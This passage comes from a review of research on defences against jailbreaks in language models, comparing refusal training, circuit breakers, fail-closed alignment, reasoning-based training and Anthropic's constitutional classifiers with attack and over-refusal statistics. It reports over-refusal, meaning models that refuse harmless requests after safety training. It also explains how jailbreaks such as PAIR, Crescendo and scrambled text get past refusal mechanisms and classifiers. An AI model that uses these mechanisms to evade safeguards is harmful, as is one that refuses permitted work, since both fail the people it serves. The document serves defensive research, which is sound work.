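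Han and colleagues report that the fixed-reply method also caused much more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b, but their main results include no over-refusal rates for the models trained against jailbreaks. They measured over-refusal in a separate experiment that taught models to mention hidden hazards, such as the choking risk in a toddler's snack, by showing the relevant safety fact to the teacher but not the student. Two of the three models handled harmless questions at least as well as before, while Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81. This kind of training might help with failures like those in the robot study, where models did not apply what they knew about a hazard.

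Consistency training can in principle cover any disguise for which a plain version of the request exists, including poems, role play and a missing template. But developers still have to produce the disguises for training, so coverage remains a problem. All the training jailbreaks in the on-policy study came from PAIR, and nobody seems to have tested the method on poems. The method is also a poor fit for ReG-QA and ActorBreaker, because their questions are not simply disguised versions of the seed question. Many of them should get an answer, so copying the refusal of the seed would often be wrong. If the model also complies with the plain request, consistency training just teaches it to comply with the disguised one.

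### Making refusal harder to switch off

Another group of defences changes how a model represents harmful content internally. Circuit breakers, the best-known example, redirect the internal states that lead to harmful output, so that the model produces nonsense instead. Because they respond to harmful content rather than the style of the prompt, they should work against many kinds of prompts that differ from the safety-training data.

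These defences work less well when the model no longer represents the content as harmful. That may be why Crescendo often got past them, and why training them on whole conversations helped against ActorBreaker.

Earlier researchers had found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal activations, roughly the difference between its average state on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppressing that direction stops the model from refusing. Coalson and Hong, at Oregon State University, tested six quite different jailbreaks and found that all of them weakened it, by up to 83%. They call models with this weakness "fail-open", because one partial failure is enough to make them comply.

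Fail-closed alignment trains a model to keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism fails. The training finds the direction that refusal depends on, blocks it, and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the new direction the model now relies on, blocks both, and trains again, for ten rounds in all. On harmless prompts, a second training goal keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. No directions are blocked when the finished model is in use, so all the refusal mechanisms it has learned can operate together.

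Coalson and Hong tested the method on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six attacks. These included GCG and several fluent attacks, such as PAIR, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, and persuasive rewrites. The table averages the results over the five models. Two of the rival defences train the model to withstand disturbances to either the vectors that represent its input or its internal activations. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse with a single direction blocked.

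| Defence | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Refusal after a harmful start | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Disturbed input vectors | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| Disturbed activations | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% |

The difference in attack success between fail-closed alignment and its closest rival is not statistically significant. Its advantage in over-refusal is clearer, although refusals on XSTest still rose from about 8% to 20%. The paper's headline compliance rate of 88.5% on benign prompts also includes everyday instructions that nearly every model answers. The models were trained on 200 other XSTest prompts, so this kind of question was not new to them, and each was tested on only 50.

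Coalson and Hong ran PAIR directly against each defended model, and it never succeeded more than 4% of the time. The defence was weakest on Gemma 2 9B, where an attack that scrambles the text of the request still worked 21.5% of the time.

There is good evidence that the method works for roughly the intended reason. On Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions only raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 1%. In a version that blocked just the latest direction in each round of training, the same intervention raised compliance to 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by different amounts and never suppressed all five. However, the other five were almost inactive on every prompt, so the model may have learned some other way to refuse that this analysis cannot detect.

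*Addition by Subtraction*, by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), applies a similar idea to individual neurons. It gradually disables the neurons most important for safety, trains the model to behave safely without them, and restores them at the end. The training used no jailbreak prompts, yet the average attack success rate over ten kinds of reworded request, including role play and false appeals to expertise, fell on all four models tested. It fell from 42% to 13% on Gemma 2 2B and from 69% to 27% on Qwen3 4B, though Qwen3 4B still complied with 58% of the requests that cited an expert.

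They also compared their method with two others on Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | Reworded requests succeed | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 5% |
| DeepRefusal | 21.8% | 48% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.1% | 4% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 17.8% | 1% |

Circuit breakers, the oldest of the three defences, did slightly better than the new method against reworded requests and had almost no over-refusal. The new method's main advantage was against attackers who can edit the model itself. Its 1% over-refusal rate is probably an underestimate, because its training data also included XSTest prompts.

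All these methods strengthen a model's response once it has detected that a request is harmful. They should therefore help against poems or role play that weaken that detection without preventing it. They are unlikely to help much when the model does not detect any harm in a question, which may be why some of ReG-QA's questions worked.

### Reasoning about the rules

A model that reasons before it answers can restate a request in plain words and check it against a policy. This should help the model recognise harmful requests despite almost any change of style, language or encoding, provided it can work out what the user wants.

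Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant policy into the model's instructions, collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy, and filters out the bad ones. It then removes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from another model that can read the policy.

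OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while avoiding over-refusal. In a published example, o1 decodes a scrambled request, identifies it as an attempted trick, and refuses. But ActorBreaker's results on o1-preview showed that reasoning about a policy does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

Smaller models can learn this way of reasoning from larger ones, but seem to learn it incompletely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that such models can keep unsafe behaviour from before this training. A method that traces unsafe replies to the original model and acts on this during use cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, so a good deal of unsafe behaviour had survived the training.

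*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two other kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both trained versions gave only safe replies when the harmful request was stated directly. When the model had to infer the request from scattered information, 18% of one version's replies and 45% of the other's were still unsafe. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. Both versions became far more likely to refuse harmless requests that contained alarming words, but they still did not reliably recognise harmful intent when they had to infer it.

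### Judging the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which builds on deliberative alignment. This training should suit natural questions like ReG-QA's, because the reward depends mainly on the model's reply rather than the user's apparent intent.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without working details, and a refusal with an explanation and an alternative. Yuan and colleagues also had to rewrite OpenAI's policy on crime so that the test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. Intent still counts when it is explicit, so if a user announces a plan to hurt people, the model should refuse to give even general information.

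The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3, its refusal-trained predecessor, by 9 percentage points on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and by 10 on openly malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less often seriously harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

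GPT-5 is also stronger in many other ways, so some of this improvement doesn't come from safe completions. In a controlled comparison on the biology prompts, models trained on safe completions and on refusals were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. On openly malicious requests related to crime, it was slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

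The safe-completion paper does not give an XSTest rate, but its model was slightly more helpful on harmless prompts and about as safe, so over-refusal does not seem to have increased. The bigger gap in the evidence is that the prompts came from ordinary use, not optimised attacks. The method also depends on a reward model that recognises harmful replies. If that model misses harm written in an unusual style, the coverage gap moves from the prompt to the reply. The gap should be smaller there, because a model's replies probably vary less than users' prompts.

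*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar research on safe and constructive replies. Its own method keeps the refusal but adds explanations and alternatives.

### Classifiers around the model

The last approach leaves the model unchanged and adds separate classifiers that can block a prompt or stop a reply. A classifier that checks replies should be useful against every kind of shift, because a reply containing the same harmful instructions is harmful whether the prompt was a poem or a blunt question.

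In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe how to train classifiers that screen a model's prompts and replies. They first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but obtaining restricted chemicals is not. Language models then generate examples of both kinds, which are translated, paraphrased and disguised. The permitted examples teach the classifiers not to block a whole subject. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

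Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by a prototype classifier system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. With a later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

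Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate classifiers for prompts and replies miss some harmful exchanges, because each part looks harmless on its own. They replaced the two with one classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. Context helps the classifier, although in the Crescendo experiment it made a harmful reply look more benign to the model itself.

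This took more computing power, so they next put a lighter classifier in front and passed only suspicious exchanges to the better one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system uses both scores to make its decision. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but does not by itself block the user.

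The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with the answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
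| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system adds far less to the cost of running a model than the first did. It adds less than 1%, assuming the first system added about as much as its 2025 predecessor. Its refusal rate is also low, at one request in 2,000, though slightly higher than that of the two systems before it.

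The ranking for robustness is much less certain because the later systems had few failures. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none would occur by chance about half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

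These results come from the developer's own tests and cover only a few kinds of weapon. A classifier trained to block requests about those weapons won't stop disinformation or fraud, and broader rules would probably block more harmless requests, since ordinary conversation is closer to those subjects than to nerve agents. The refusal rate of one in 2,000 is also an average over all traffic. Working scientists may be refused far more often, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.
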